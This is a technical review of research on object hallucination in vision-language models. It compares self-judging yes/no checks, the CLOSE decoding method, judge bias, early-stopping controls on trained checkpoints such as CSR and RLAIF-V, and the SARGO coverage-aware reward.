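Qwen3-VL is much stronger than LLaVA, but it was no better at denying its own hallucinations, and it was worse on AMBER. This may be because the errors a stronger model still makes involve harder objects. The approval rates may also be slightly too high, because annotators overlook some objects and the CHAIR script miscounts some words.

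### Ranking well and still saying yes

The last column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well the probability of "yes" separates real objects from hallucinated ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher yes-probability than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

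A model can have an AUROC of 0.95 and still approve 56% of its hallucinations, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, while the verdict depends on whether a probability exceeds 0.5. For example, a model that gives real objects 0.9999 and a false one 0.97 ranks them perfectly but approves all of them. Qwen3-VL's probabilities are much like this. Rejecting the least certain 35% of objects requires a cutoff of 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL but only 0.75 for LLaVA.

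Wang and Lai conclude that no cutoff separates confident hallucinations from real objects. This is strictly true because the two groups overlap, but the amount of overlap differs a lot between models. Among objects that a model said were present, their denial rates and AUROC values allow a rough estimate of how often it gave a real object a higher probability than a hallucinated one. The share must have been above 90% for Qwen3-VL on AMBER, and it was roughly 75% to 90% for LLaVA on COCO. Ranking objects by probability can therefore still detect many of the errors that a model approved.

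Training methods differ in how much of this information they use. RLAIF-V counts rejected claims, so it treats probabilities of 0.97 and 0.9999 alike. OSCAR's probability reward preserves their order but separates them by only 0.03.

### The cost of rejecting more

Wang and Lai built a system called CLOSE that acts on the ranking while the model writes:

1. When the model names a new kind of object, CLOSE pauses the caption and asks the yes/no question with only the image.
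2. It compares the yes-probability with those of objects from earlier images. A memory of 100 to 200 unlabeled images is enough to start.
3. It refuses the object if the probability falls in the lowest part of the ranking, such as the lowest 20%.
4. After a refusal, CLOSE returns to the point before the object, bans its names, and lets the model continue.
5. A table of related words catches the object if it comes back under another name. In one caption, LLaVA wrote "bowel" after CLOSE had banned "bowl".

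The full system also uses the model's hidden states, but the yes/no question works alone. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images:

| Share of objects refused | Hallucinated mentions left | Real mentions lost | CHAIRs | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 0 of 1,232 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 210 | 76 | 30.6 | 76.4 |
| 50% | 23 | 425 | 4.4 | 53.3 |

At the 20% setting, the yes/no question removes about three hallucinations for each real object lost. Going from 20% to 50% removes another 187 hallucinations but also 349 more real objects, or nearly two for each hallucination. By then, most of the easily separated errors are gone, and the remaining ones are hard to distinguish from real objects using this question.

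With one cutoff for the whole caption, the share of real objects that self-asking wrongly rejects rises from 5–18% in the first fifth of the caption to 30–50% in the last fifth, depending on the model and dataset.

### Correct answers and wrong rankings

A question about one object is an easy test for a judge. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on whole answers. They started with correct answers and had a model change a visual fact, such as a color, count or position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. The judge then had to score the original above the altered answer.

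Each judge also answered the visual question directly, which divides its errors into two kinds. If a judge fails to prefer the correct answer and also gets the direct question wrong, it probably misperceived the image. If it gets the direct question right, it had usable visual information and didn't apply it.

| Judge | Pairs misranked | Direct answer also wrong | Direct answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
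| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Flex-Judge is a vision-language model trained to judge from text-only examples, and Perception-Judge is the version that Park and colleagues trained further.

Qwen answered correctly when asked directly about more than half of its errors. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result fits RLAIF-V's finding that checking single claims works much better than scoring whole answers. The text being judged seems to influence the verdict. Wang and Lai found a smaller effect of the same kind when they placed the caption before their yes/no question. The models then approved 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points more of the hallucinations, while their approval of real objects changed by at most 2 points.

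Park and colleagues call this problem perceptual judgment bias. Judges were better at rejecting answers that also contained faulty reasoning, so some of their apparent skill comes from spotting bad text. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) connects this reliance on text with a preference for informative answers. In a self-rewarding loop, that preference could lead the model to choose a caption that adds a bench over one that leaves it out.

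In this test, Qwen judged answers that were not its own, with errors that another model had inserted on purpose. When a model judges its own captions, the same misperception can lead it to make an error and then approve it, so the 14.0% probably understates the problem for self-rewarding. The definition of a misranked pair also includes ties, which are harmless in a system that drops tied answers, as RLAIF-V does. A wrong preference, however, trains the model to favor the worse answer.

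### A worked model of shared errors

The following example is illustrative and not based on measurements. Two captions describe the earlier picture of the dog, the frisbee, the person and the car. They are identical except that one mentions the car, which is in the picture, and the other mentions a bench, which is not. The judge answers one yes/no question about the car and one about the bench, and the caption with fewer rejected objects wins.

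Let $d$ be the detection rate, the probability that the judge denies the bench. Let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the probability that it denies the car. If the two answers are independent, then

$$P(\text{correct order}) = d(1-f), \qquad P(\text{wrong order}) = f(1-d)$$

In all other cases, the captions tie and form no pair. With the highest and lowest detection rates from Wang and Lai's tests, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, near the middle of their range, the model gives:

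| Kind of error | $d$ | Correct order | No pair | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected 62% of the time | 0.62 | 58.9% | 39.2% | 1.9% |
| Detected 44% of the time | 0.44 | 41.8% | 55.4% | 2.8% |
| Never detected | 0 | 0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

With average detection rates, the judge orders only about half of the possible pairs correctly, but at least 93% of the pairs it forms are right, so a mediocre judge can still be useful for training.

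If the judge never detects that the bench is hallucinated, 95% of the comparisons produce no preference pair, so DPO leaves the error uncorrected. In the remaining 5%, the judge wrongly marks the car as absent, so the caption with the bench wins. Training then reinforces the error by making the bench more likely and the car less likely.

The amount of reinforcement depends heavily on how the system handles ties. SIMA's critic has to pick one of two answers. If such a judge chose at random between tied captions, the caption with the bench would win 52.5% of the comparisons, which is close to neutral. But a judge with a language prior might favor the bench because parks often have benches. If it did so in 70% of ties, the bench caption would win 71.5% of the comparisons, and DPO would reinforce it strongly.

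Real captions also mention several objects. Suppose the judge catches a false backpack in a caption but misses a false bench. The whole caption loses, so training makes both objects less likely. So undetected errors can decline if they tend to appear alongside detected ones. But if the winning caption contains the bench and the losing one doesn't, training makes the bench more likely.

### The errors that remain

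Because the detection rate is an average, a rate of 62% could mean that the judge has a 62% chance of catching each error, or that it always catches 62% of errors and never catches the rest. Repeated training helps with all of the errors in the first case, but only with the detectable ones in the second.

In the second case, the model produces 100 hallucinations before training, 62 of them detectable. If training removes nine tenths of those 62 and none of the other 38, about 44 hallucinations remain. The model would approve 86% of them, up from 38% before training, even though training had reinforced none of them. It would also be a much less useful judge in the next round, which may be one reason gains flatten in systems such as OSCAR.

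A growing share of confident hallucinations is weak evidence of reinforcement unless their number on the same images also grows.

Theory points to the same dividing line. In the worked model, the probability of a correct order minus the probability of a wrong one is exactly $d - f$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that this difference, called Youden's index or $J$, also sets the direction of learning in a simple model of GRPO with an unreliable judge. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers to a prompt, it changes over time as

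$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer when $J$ is positive, stay as common when it is zero, and spread when it is negative. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards for a programming task, and accuracy rose or fell as the sign of $J$ predicted.

The detection and false-alarm rates from Wang and Lai put $J$ between roughly 0.35 and 0.61, so hallucination should decline on average. For an error that the judge never detects, $J$ is $-f$, which is zero or slightly below, and the theory predicts that the error will persist or slowly spread even while the average improves. The theory covers GRPO and not DPO, but the worked model gives the same result for preference pairs.

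### Left alone or reinforced

Nobody seems to have tracked a vision-language model's confident hallucinations through several rounds of self-rewarding training. The evidence comes from related settings and differs by type of judge.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks with weak tests that accept some incorrect programs. The share of these wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat in two of the three model families and declined slightly in the third. This setup is the closest match to a judge that is right on average but misses certain errors, and the result supports the view that training mostly leaves such errors unchanged. However, the tests are fixed programs, so they don't share a language prior with the model.

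Judging answers by agreement looks riskier. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) reports that under majority voting, even a slight early lead for a wrong answer can grow over repeated updates until that answer dominates. The paper's method adds a frozen judge and is more stable, but it can still reinforce a wrong answer that most samples share and the judge scores highly. These observations come from visual reasoning examples, so they show that reinforcement happens but not how often.

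The effect of reward errors also depends on whether the reference model stays fixed. *SIMIT* (2026) proves that with a fixed reference, a majority-vote reward suppresses a correct minority answer, but further exact updates do not make the damage worse. In the formula for the optimal model behind DPO, the reward rescales the reference probabilities, and with a fixed reference this happens only once. CSR and OSCAR replace the reference after every round, so the rescaling can compound. If a wrong answer's reward advantage raises its odds by 22% in one round, three rounds would raise them by 82%. This calculation assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum and that the judge makes the same mistake each time, so real training would probably show a smaller effect.

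Text-only models give some reason for concern. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors through the stages of training. In one Llama-based model, they were 13.7 times as common at the end as in the base model. Most of that increase had occurred by the end of the DPO stage, and the final reinforcement-learning stage added another 37%. However, "confident" here means the model gives its wrong answer a high probability, and the training did not use the model's own verdicts. Preference training can therefore make a model more certain of its errors even without a self-judging loop.

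For vision-language models, POPE is the best available proxy for how often a model approves its own perceptual errors. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), DPO on judge-checked pairs raised precision from 89.9% to between 90.3% and 90.7%, while recall fell from 79.1% to about 78%. These figures imply that the model wrongly answered yes for 8.9% of absent objects before training and 8.0–8.5% afterwards. POPE accuracy also barely changed after CSR and OSCAR, although both made captions much more accurate. Training thus seems to change models' captions far more than their answers to questions about objects. This would be expected if training left most confident hallucinations uncorrected, but POPE's questions cover a fixed list of objects rather than the ones a model has hallucinated.

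A judge that checks single claims and drops ties probably leaves most of its blind spots unchanged. Voting, likelihood and forced choices are more likely to reinforce them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) states that the broader question of when training without labels works is unsettled. It would be fairly easy to test for reinforcement directly by asking the model the same questions about the same images after every round and counting the hallucinated objects it approves.

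### Signals in the hidden states

A model can approve an object even when its hidden states, the vectors it computes while writing, suggest a problem. CLOSE computes four signals from them:

- how much the vector for the object's name changes when a plain gray image replaces the photograph
- how unusual the vector is compared with those of earlier objects
- how far the vector just before the name has moved away from the image's features since the caption began
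- how undecided the model was about the next word

CLOSE combines the four rankings and treats the riskiest 12.5% of objects as hallucinated and the safest half as real. It then trains a linear classifier on these provisional labels. It uses human annotations only to help choose which layers of the network to read.

This classifier placed 68% to 82% of confident hallucinations among the riskiest 35% of objects, but only 17% to 29% of approved real objects. Because real objects are far more common, the flagged group would still contain about two approved real objects for every confident hallucination, given LLaVA's counts on COCO and values near the middle of these ranges. Using the hidden states without the yes/no answer is therefore a poor way to decide which objects to reject.

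CLOSE gives the yes/no answer a weight of 0.7 and the hidden-state score a weight of 0.3. At the 20% setting, this combination left LLaVA with 183 hallucinated mentions, compared with 210 for the yes/no answer alone, and lost 50 real mentions instead of 76. At the 50% setting the gain was small, with 19 hallucinations left instead of 23.

The result suggests that some confident hallucinations are not failures of the vision encoder. If the hidden states distinguish them from real objects, the model has some information that its answer doesn't reflect. But part of the signal may have little to do with the image. On LLaVA, the third signal mostly measures how late in the caption an object appears, and objects mentioned later are more often hallucinated.

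CLOSE also shows that a hallucinated object can get past a check when the model uses a different word for it. When CLOSE checked only words in the AMBER benchmark's vocabulary, Qwen3-VL's hallucinated objects outside that vocabulary rose from 153 to 210 on 500 AMBER images. With a much larger vocabulary, total hallucinations fell from 312 to 9, but the captions lost 24% of their real objects.

### Training the judge on small visual errors

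Park and colleagues instead trained the judge. Each of their roughly 3,000 examples has a correct answer, a copy with a changed visual fact, and a third version that also has faulty reasoning. They used GRPO to train the judge to rank the three in that order, with a reward of 1 for the correct ranking, 0 for the reverse, and 1/3 or 2/3 for rankings in between.

The resulting Perception-Judge misranked 14.3% of the pairs that differ only in a visual fact, down from 23.5% for Flex-Judge, the model it was trained from. Qwen misranked 30.5%. Errors fell by 46% where the judge answered correctly when asked directly about the visual fact, and by 29% where it answered wrongly. The training therefore mainly helped the judge use what it already perceived.

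The test resembles the training data, so this measure is favorable. Agreement with human preferences improved much less. Excluding ties, Flex-Judge agreed with people on 62.3% of pairs. Training on ordinary preference pairs raised this to 64.1%, and training on the altered answers with the ranking reward raised it to 64.8%. Some of the data also came from proprietary models, so a system using this judge would no longer be fully self-rewarding. Park and colleagues tested the judge only as an evaluator and did not use it to train a captioning model.

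*MJ1* (2026) addresses the same weakness by having its judge describe the image first, then split the answers into claims and check each claim against that description. This should reduce the influence of the answers' wording. But if the description mistakes a low wall for a bench, a false claim that there is a bench will still pass.

### Correcting the caption as it is written

A model's judgments of its own output can also guide generation without changing its weights, as in CLOSE. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made this faster by training a small scorer to predict the model's judgments. They call each short phrase of a caption a phase, and found that LLaVA hallucinated most often at the start of a phase.

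1. LLaVA describes images under normal conditions and under conditions that provoke errors, such as added noise or a prompt that invites invented details.
2. LLaVA then checks every phrase against the clean image and answers yes or no.
3. These labels train a CLIP model to score accurate phrases above inaccurate ones.
4. During writing, the CLIP model scores each new phrase. If the score is too low, the method tries other first words, and then pushes the model away from what it would write for a noisy image.

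On AMBER, correction with a scorer trained on LLaVA's verdicts lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 7.8 to 3.9 and the share of captions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 20.1%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. Using an ordinary CLIP model as the scorer instead raised CHAIR to 8.7 and lowered coverage to 41.7%, so training on the verdicts helped. When the correction started partway through a phrase, CHAIR fell only to 6.1.

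CLOSE did better in Wang and Lai's test on the same benchmark. At its 20% setting, it reached a CHAIR of 2.2 with 50.3% coverage, and writing took 31% longer. Phase-wise decoding at its strictest setting took about four times as long as an earlier correction method by Favero and colleagues.

The scorer also inherits LLaVA's perceptual errors. When checked against AMBER's annotations, 87% of LLaVA's labels were correct. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to LLaVA's high-confidence labels, which lowered CHAIR from the 4.7 measured without weighting. But when LLaVA hallucinates with high confidence, the hallucinated phrase is labeled accurate in the training data, and that label gets a high weight.

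A scorer from another model can avoid this problem if the two models make different mistakes. InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, so Zhang and colleagues gave it the scorer trained on LLaVA's verdicts. InstructBLIP's CHAIR score fell from 8.4 to 4.4, and its coverage rose from 46.4% to 47.8%.

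## Whether trained models see better or name fewer objects

A model can lower its hallucination rate by recognizing more of its errors or by naming fewer objects that it might get wrong. Lee tried to separate the two explanations by re-testing four public checkpoints trained from LLaVA-1.5-7B: CSR, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and HA-DPO. CHAIR-DPO was trained with a reward based on CHAIR, and HA-DPO was trained to reject answers that contain deliberately inserted hallucinations. All the models described the same 500 COCO images.

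| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | Object categories per caption | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.39 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 89.7 |
| + RLAIF-V | 3.39 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93.4 |
| + CHAIR-DPO | 3.90 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 77.6 |
| + CSR | 5.49 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75.1 |
| + HA-DPO | 12.07 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 |

Lee's results support the reduction in CHAIRi that Zhou and colleagues reported for CSR. Lee's figure is slightly lower than the 6.1 they measured after the second round, which appears to be the round the public checkpoint comes from. But CSR's recall fell by 14.5 points. Zhou and colleagues published caption lengths for every round but not recall, and length is a poor substitute. RLAIF-V's captions, for example, became longer but named a third fewer kinds of object.

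Many object mentions repeat a category the caption has already named, so these figures count each category once per caption. About 26.4% of the categories the base model named were false, compared with 11.4% for CSR. Per 100 captions, CSR reduced false categories from about 85 to 25 and real ones from about 236 to 192. It therefore removed about 60 false categories and lost about 44 real ones, while RLAIF-V removed about 69 and lost about 36.

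### Stopping the base model early

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, so a model can avoid many of them by stopping sooner. Lee used early stopping as a control. A model ends its caption by choosing a special end token, which it scores alongside ordinary words at every step. Adding a constant $b$ to the end token's score makes the model stop earlier. For example, if the end token has a probability of 0.05 and the most likely word has 0.40, the caption ends there once $b$ reaches $\log 8 \approx 2.1$.

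When the model always picks the most probable token, the constant $b$ has no effect until it makes the end token the most probable. The new caption is then the old one cut short, so a single run gives the captions for every positive $b$. Lee raised $b$ until the base model's recall matched that of a trained model, then compared their hallucination rates. To avoid fitting $b$ to noise, he chose it on half of the images and compared the rates on the other half, over five random splits.

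The control leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the early-stopped model uses the image exactly as well as before. If it matches a trained model's hallucination rate at the same recall, that rate is no evidence of better perception. With $H$ for CHAIRi, Lee defines

$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = H_{\text{base}} - H_{\text{trained}}, \qquad \Delta_S = H_{\text{stopped}} - H_{\text{trained}}, \qquad s = 1 - \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_{\text{raw}}}$$

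where $H_{\text{stopped}}$ is the base model's rate once its recall matches the trained model's. The share $s$ is the part of the gain that early stopping reproduces.

For CSR, the raw gain is 14.39 − 5.49 = 8.90 points. At CSR's recall, the early-stopped base model has a CHAIRi of about 6.77, which leaves CSR ahead by 1.28 points. The share is therefore 1 − 1.28/8.90, or 86%. Lee repeated the measurement on 500 other COCO images:

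| Model | Raw gain | Left at equal recall | Share reproduced | Raw gain, held-out | Left at equal recall, held-out | Share reproduced, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.00 | 4.26 | 61% | 11.86 | 4.99 | 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77% | 11.84 | 4.61 | 61% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86% | 9.62 | 2.46 | 74% |

HA-DPO had a much smaller raw gain, and no measurable part of it remained at equal recall.

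On AMBER, early stopping reproduced all of CSR's gain, 64% of CHAIR-DPO's and 20% of RLAIF-V's. RLAIF-V's coverage there fell by only 1.8 points, so lower coverage can explain little of its improvement.

### What remains at equal recall

At equal recall on COCO, CSR keeps an advantage of 1.3 to 2.5 CHAIRi points, and RLAIF-V keeps an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0. CSR's advantage is uncertain on the first set of images, where the 95% interval includes zero (−0.03 to 2.75). On the held-out set, the interval is 1.10 to 3.58.

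Even this remainder may make CSR look better than it is. The trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the early-stopped captions with the same recall, and the extra text mostly repeats objects already mentioned. This repetition lowers CHAIRi, as it may have done for VISE. Multiplying Lee's rates by the number of object mentions gives the number of false mentions. Each cell of this table gives the trained model's value first and the early-stopped base model's second.

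| Model | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Object mentions per caption | False mentions per 100 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 / 7.7 | 14.8 / 22.4 | 5.5 / 4.6 | 19 / 35 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 / 6.3 | 14.0 / 18.6 | 5.9 / 4.2 | 23 / 26 |
| CSR | 5.5 / 6.8 | 21.0 / 20.0 | 6.2 / 4.3 | 34 / 29 |

CSR has a lower CHAIRi than the base model stopped at the same recall, but it makes slightly more false mentions, and slightly more of its captions contain one. Its CHAIRi is lower on these images only because it mentions real objects more often. RLAIF-V's advantage is real, because it makes about half as many false mentions as its early-stopped counterpart.

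Lee tested the 7B version of RLAIF-V, which Yu and colleagues trained on the 34B judge's labels rather than on labels it produced itself. Lee's results therefore don't establish that checking single claims works better than likelihood with a CLIP score.

The checkpoints also differ in how they were trained. CSR's apparently had two rounds on prompts from LLaVA's instruction data, while RLAIF-V's had four on a mixture of sources that included film stills, landmarks and questions about text in images. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of self-judging from those of the judge's size, the form of the question, the data or the number of rounds. Yu and colleagues' 12B model, which judged its own answers, would be a better test, but Lee did not include it, and it would need a stopping curve from its own base model.

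### Whether the image matters more after training

Lee also tested more directly whether training made the models use the image better. He took the base model's captions, which contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of false ones, and had each trained model assign probabilities to the same words. A useful change would lower the probability of false objects much more than that of real ones. He then repeated the test with a different image in the prompt, which should remove most of the improvement if it comes from the image.

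The preference for real objects that RLAIF-V gained in training depended on having the correct image. Training made false objects about 67 times less probable relative to real ones with the correct image, but only 2.3 times less probable with the wrong one. For CSR, the factors were 1.4 and 1.7, so its small preference for real objects did not depend on having the correct image. For CHAIR-DPO, the factor was 1.7 with either image.

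This suggests that CSR learned which mentions are risky from the text, perhaps from the kind of object or its position in the caption. That would make it more cautious without helping it recognize objects. However, the test forces each model to follow the base model's wording. CSR may avoid many false objects by wording its captions differently several words earlier, which the test would miss.

Results on POPE's yes/no questions don't show better perception either. CSR's accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of the base model's on all three kinds of question. RLAIF-V's accuracy fell by 3.4 to 5.6 points because it answered yes less often. When Lee shifted the base model's threshold so that it answered yes as rarely as RLAIF-V did, the two models' accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. None of the four models differed significantly from the base model on MMStar, the test of general ability.

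The evidence on CSR mostly suggests that the trained model names fewer objects rather than seeing better. RLAIF-V seems to use the image better when it writes captions, but that improvement does not carry over to POPE.

### Longer captions recover few objects

The early-stopping control might suggest that the trained models simply stop too soon. Lee checked this by lowering the end token's score, which makes a model keep writing. The table covers reductions up to the point where 5% of the captions would reach the 512-token limit.

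| Model | Words per caption | Object categories per caption | Lost recall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 93 → 98 | 2.16 → 2.17 | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 78 → 117 | 2.06 → 2.13 | 9% |
| CSR | 75 → 90 | 2.17 → 2.21 | 4% |

Between 94% and 96% of the object mentions added with more room repeated a category already in the caption. For instance, RLAIF-V had already named the people and the cake in a wedding picture, and it used the extra room to add a sentence about the bride and groom enjoying their cake. HA-DPO recovered 58% of its much smaller loss.

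Ending captions early reproduces much of the gain, but the trained models write captions of nearly normal length and leave certain objects out. The base model could name many of those objects. Its captions of the same images included 47% to 48% of the real object categories that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR missed.

Lee therefore tried adding the missing objects back to the trained model's captions. When the base model's caption named an object that the trained model's caption lacked, and the base model had given the word a high enough probability, he appended a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." He set the probability cutoff on the first 500 images so that recall would return to the base model's level, then applied it to the held-out images.

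CSR's recall rose from 64.7 to 79.7, but the share of the categories it named that were false also rose, from 12.2% to 25.8%, barely below the base model's 26.9%. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage over the base model and ended at 21.6%. More than half of the objects that Lee's method appended were false.

Restoring only the real objects is so hard because CSR leaves out a mix of real and hallucinated ones. Of the categories that the base model named and CSR left out, 41.8% were real, compared with 73.1% of all the categories the base model named, so CSR tends to drop the more doubtful ones.

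### Precision, recall and F1

Lee counted each category once per caption and found no significant gain in F1 for any of the four models on either set of images. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | Change in F1, first set | Change in F1, held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | +1.8 [−0.01, 4.0] | +0.5 [−1.3, 2.2] |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.4 [−2.4, 1.8] | −0.5 [−2.4, 1.3] |
| CSR | −1.2 [−3.1, 0.9] | −2.0 [−3.9, −0.2] |
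| HA-DPO | +0.4 [−1.0, 1.9] | +1.2 [−0.2, 2.4] |

The only F1 change whose interval excludes zero is CSR's drop on the held-out images. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and many users would mind an invented object more than a missing one. F0.5, which gives precision more weight, is 74.9 for the base model and 82.9 for CSR when calculated from Lee's figures for the first set. Whether CSR's captions are better therefore depends on how much worse a false object is than an omission. Cutting the base model's captions short also trades recall for precision, so a high F0.5 would not show that CSR sees better.

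### Withholding doubtful objects

A short, reliable description is often more useful than a full one that includes objects that aren't there, so it can be reasonable for a model to leave out what it isn't sure of. How much the omissions matter depends on the use. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* warns that cautious generation may suppress useful details, which can itself do harm in assistive or safety-critical applications. A blind person who asks for a description of a street needs to know about a car even if the model is unsure of it.

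If withholding is the aim, the fair question is how well a model chooses what to withhold. Wang and Lai provide a good comparison, because CLOSE withholds the objects that the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B doubts most. Their 500 COCO images were different from Lee's, but the base model performed almost identically on both sets. These are the results when each category counts once per caption:

| System | Named categories that are false | Object recall |
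|---|---|---|
| Base model, Lee's images | 26.4% | 80.5 |
| + CSR | 11.4% | 66.0 |
| + RLAIF-V | 7.4% | 68.4 |
| Base model, Wang and Lai's images | 25.9% | 80.1 |
| + CLOSE, refusing 20% | 13.3% | 77.8 |
| + CLOSE, refusing 30% | 7.7% | 71.7 |

At the 30% setting, CLOSE beats CSR on both measures. It has roughly the same share of false categories as RLAIF-V and higher recall. At the 20% setting, Lee's version of F1 rises from 77.0 to 82.0, a larger gain than any of the four trained models made. The base model therefore already had the information needed to select much better than CSR learned to.

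The problem also appears in methods that reduce hallucination while the model writes. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, evaluated six of these methods on three models and four benchmarks. Methods that lowered hallucination rates also lowered object recall, coverage or the amount of detail, and their gains did not reliably carry over to broader tests of perception and reasoning.

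### Other baselines and newer models

Early stopping is only one way to make a model more cautious, and the share of the gain that a baseline reproduces depends on which one Lee used. For CSR on the first set of images, he found:

- Cutting each base caption to the number of words in CSR's caption reproduced 28% of the gain.
- Cutting it to the same number of object mentions reproduced 57%.
- Asking the base model to describe the image "briefly" reproduced 33%.

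The brief captions had a recall of 79.0, only 1.5 points below the full ones. At that recall, their CHAIRi was 11.46, compared with 13.15 for early stopping, although the difference could be due to chance. Changing the prompt therefore produced a third of CSR's gain with about a tenth of its loss of recall. Better baselines than early stopping evidently exist, so 86% is not an upper limit on what an untrained model can reproduce. The captions that Lee made longer show that this figure also doesn't measure cause.

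The more serious limitation is that Lee tested only one base model, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023, with one prompt and one way of choosing tokens. That model starts with a high hallucination rate, and a newer one might lose less coverage. *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from newer models trained with three existing preference methods, mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO. On Qwen3-VL-4B, AMBER coverage fell from 74.2% to between 66.6% and 68.8%, and object recall fell by 2.7 to 4.2 points. Both also fell with all three methods on Qwen3-VL-8B.

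On Gemma3-4B, OPA-DPO lowered coverage by 3.0 points, while the other two methods left it about the same. So the loss of coverage extends beyond LLaVA-1.5, but it does not always occur. None of these three methods is self-rewarding, and nobody has yet applied Lee's stopping control to a self-rewarding system on a newer model. VISE would be an obvious candidate for that test, since its recall rose slightly.

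### A reward that counts coverage

CHAIR-DPO lost 15 points of recall, and the CHAIR score used to train it does not count omissions. SARGO, a reinforcement learning method based on GRPO, adds a penalty for omissions. It is not self-rewarding, because it uses 10,000 COCO images with object annotations and human captions.

SARGO compares each new caption with the one that the original model wrote for the same image. Let $C$ be the share of annotated objects that the new caption names, and $C_0$ the share that the original caption names. The relative loss and gain in coverage are

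$$L = \max\Big(0, \frac{C_0 - C}{C_0}\Big), \qquad G = \max\Big(0, \frac{C - C_0}{1 - C_0}\Big)$$

If $h$ is the share of named categories that are false, the caption's factuality score is

$$r = 1 - 0.7\,h - 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[h>0]$$

From these, SARGO computes a penalty for hallucination and one for missing coverage, and combines them into a reward:

$$d_{\text{hall}} = 1 - (1-L)\,r, \qquad d_{\text{cov}} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \sqrt{L} - G\big), \qquad R = q\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{hall}}^2 + d_{\text{cov}}^2}{2}}\right)$$

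The factor $q$ is 1 for a normal caption and falls toward 0 if the caption is very short or repetitive. The factor $1-L$ reduces the credit for accuracy when a caption leaves out objects that are in the image.

For the picture of the dog, the frisbee, the person and the car, suppose that the original model named the dog, the frisbee, the person and a bench. With $q = 1$, four possible captions earn these rewards:

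| The caption names | False share $h$ | Coverage $C$ | Reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, frisbee | 0 | 1/2 | 0.39 |
| dog, frisbee, person, bench | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.51 |
| dog, frisbee, person | 0 | 3/4 | 0.65 |
| dog, frisbee, person, car | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The short caption without an error now scores lower than the longer one that wrongly mentions the bench. RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims would rank the short caption higher. The best way to raise the score is to leave out the bench and mention the car.

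SARGO also changes how training distributes the reward across a caption's words. It gives the model the annotations as extra text and measures how much more or less probable each word becomes. When a caption scores badly both overall and on factuality, words that the annotations support receive a smaller share of the penalty. For example, if a caption correctly mentions a person but includes a bench that isn't in the image, the penalty falls mainly on "bench" and less on "person".

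| Model | CHAIRi | Object recall | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.3 → 5.8 | 75.7 → 75.9 | 8.0 → 3.9 | 74.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.1 → 6.0 | 74.1 → 77.8 | 7.8 → 4.7 | 74.7 → 76.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 11.2 → 5.7 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 68.7 → 70.2 |

Hallucination fell on all three models while coverage rose slightly, so lower coverage cannot explain the gains. Training can evidently reduce hallucination without the loss of coverage that Lee found. The reward resembles CHAIR, as OSCAR's did, but the AMBER results show the same pattern.

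The ablations on Qwen3-VL-4B confirm that the coverage term matters. Without it, CHAIRi was about the same at 5.4, but recall fell to 68.3 and AMBER coverage to 62.3%. Someone who looked only at CHAIRi would have preferred that version. Removing the quality factor $q$ made CHAIRi even more misleading. It fell to 3.0 because the model wrote extremely short answers, and AMBER coverage fell to 58.0%.

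However, ordinary GRPO with the same reward left CHAIRi at 10.3 on this model, so the reduction to 5.8 also required the word-level weights. Both the reward and the weights come from the annotations.

A self-rewarding model can check the objects it has named, but it has no list of the ones it left out, so it would need another source for them. Its other samples for the same image could supply candidates, much as the base model's captions did for Lee. But well under half of Lee's candidates were real, so the model would have to check them first. Alternatively, Lee suggests building preference pairs from answers with similar recall. Training could then no longer favor an answer just because it names fewer objects.

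### Hallucinations that CHAIR miscounts

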